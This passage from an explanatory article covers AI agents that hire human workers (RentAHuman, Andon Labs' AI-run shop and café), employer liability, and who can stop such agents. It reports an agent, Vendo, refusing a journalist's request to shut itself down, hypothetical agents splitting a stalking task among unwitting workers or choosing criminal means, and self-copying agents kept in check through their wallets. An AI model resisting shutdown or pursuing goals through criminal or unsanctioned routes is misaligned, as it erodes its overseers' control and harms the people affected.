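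A *Wired* journalist offered his services on the platform at $20 an hour, well under the default rate of $50, and got no offers, according to Futurism. According to Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* (2026), about 70 agents had joined in the early days, and a $40 job to collect a parcel attracted 30 applicants but still hadn't been done two days later. Gadget Review could confirm one payment, to the head of an AI company.

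RentAHuman has hundreds of thousands of workers but few agents with both a budget and a reason to hire them. In Suarez's novels, by contrast, Sobol gives his Daemon money and plenty of tasks and makes it search for people to do them.

### Who employs the worker, and who is liable?

Software has directed workers on a large scale since ride-hailing firms such as Uber began using it to offer trips, set fares and suspend drivers with low ratings. Uber's directors answer for that software, and drivers can take the company to court. Courts still disagree about the drivers' legal status. According to Jurist's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that they were workers entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their work so tightly. An Amsterdam appeal court took the opposite view of similar drivers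 in January 2026. France's highest court changed its position in 2025 after Uber altered its app.

The British reasoning matters for AI agents because the more exactly a program specifies a job, the more the worker resembles an employee. A task on RentAHuman can specify the place, the time and the photograph that proves the work. But the worker has no clear employer. An agent is not a legal person, so the contract must be with the developer who built it, the company that owns the account, or the website, and the worker may not know who any of them are.

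| | Uber driver | Staff at Andon Market | RentAHuman worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives instructions | Uber's software | Luna | An agent or a person, often impossible to tell which |
| Who pays | Uber, from fares | Andon Labs, on guaranteed wages | The customer, through the site |
| Whom the worker can sue | Uber | Andon Labs | Unclear |
| Who can stop the software | Uber | Andon Labs | Whoever runs the agent |

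Andon Labs avoided the problem by employing everyone itself. Its staff have ordinary legal protection, and Petersson says the Stockholm café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* raises the question of who would be responsible if a customer got food poisoning there. As long as a company employs the baristas and owns the business, the customer can sue that company. The question becomes difficult only if Mona's employer is one of the ownerless companies that legal scholars have proposed.

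Crime is harder to deal with because criminal guilt usually depends on what a person intended or knew. The lawyer writing in Jurist describes an agent whose user asks it to find out everything about someone's daily routine. The agent could split the job into small errands and give each to a different stranger. No worker would know enough to be guilty of anything, much like the people in *Daemon* who pass weapon parts from hand to hand. A court could still punish the user, who plainly meant harm in this example. But if a user sets a harmless goal and the agent chooses a criminal way to reach it, there may be nobody to punish.

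### Who can switch the agent off?

Andon Labs could stop Luna in minutes by cancelling its card and closing its accounts. Anthropic, which supplies the model, could also cut off its access. The shop's staff cannot stop it, although Felix can ignore an instruction, usually without consequences. If the agent were stopped, Andon Labs would still owe wages and rent.

During the Fortune trial, a journalist asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. Petersson joked about self-preservation. But the journalist had no authority over Vendo, and a shop manager shouldn't resign whenever a customer demands it. Refusing its owner would be more worrying, though the owner could still cut off its money without Vendo's agreement.

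If agents start making copies of themselves, as Qu and colleagues expect, people could also keep the power to stop them by controlling their money. A developer might share one digital wallet with all the copies, give each its own wallet and take a share of its surplus, or give each its own wallet and take nothing. The developer could halt copies that share a wallet by emptying it. Qu and colleagues expect the first two arrangements, which pay the developer, to appear before the third. That is mildly reassuring, but a developer who earns money from the agents has a reason not to stop them.

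When Andon Labs opened the shop, it wrote that no one's livelihood depended on an AI's judgement alone, "for now". It predicted that eventually "humans will not be able to stay in the loop" and such guarantees would become unworkable. That conclusion does not follow, because a company can guarantee wages without checking each of its agent's decisions, just as shareholders do not check a manager's rota. Whether companies keep guaranteeing wages will depend on employment law and on what it costs them.

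### Robots instead of hired hands

Andon Labs said in April that Luna had to hire people because general-purpose robotics "isn't quite there yet". But robots are starting to do some physical work. Mercedes-Benz, for example, has tested humanoid robots from the American company Apptronik in its factories.

A café is harder to automate than a production line, because the work changes from minute to minute and customers get in the way. A hypothetical robot barista that performs 200 actions in a shift and gets 96 per cent of them right would make eight mistakes, such as spilling or dropping something, and somebody would have to be there to deal with them. One person might look after several robots, so an agent could need far fewer staff long before it needs none.

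Robots would not replace everyone these agents relied on. The founders had to sign the lease on Luna's shop, and a company with human owners employs the staff. Mona could apply for its outdoor seating permit by itself only because the police website did not ask for BankID, the electronic ID that Swedes use.
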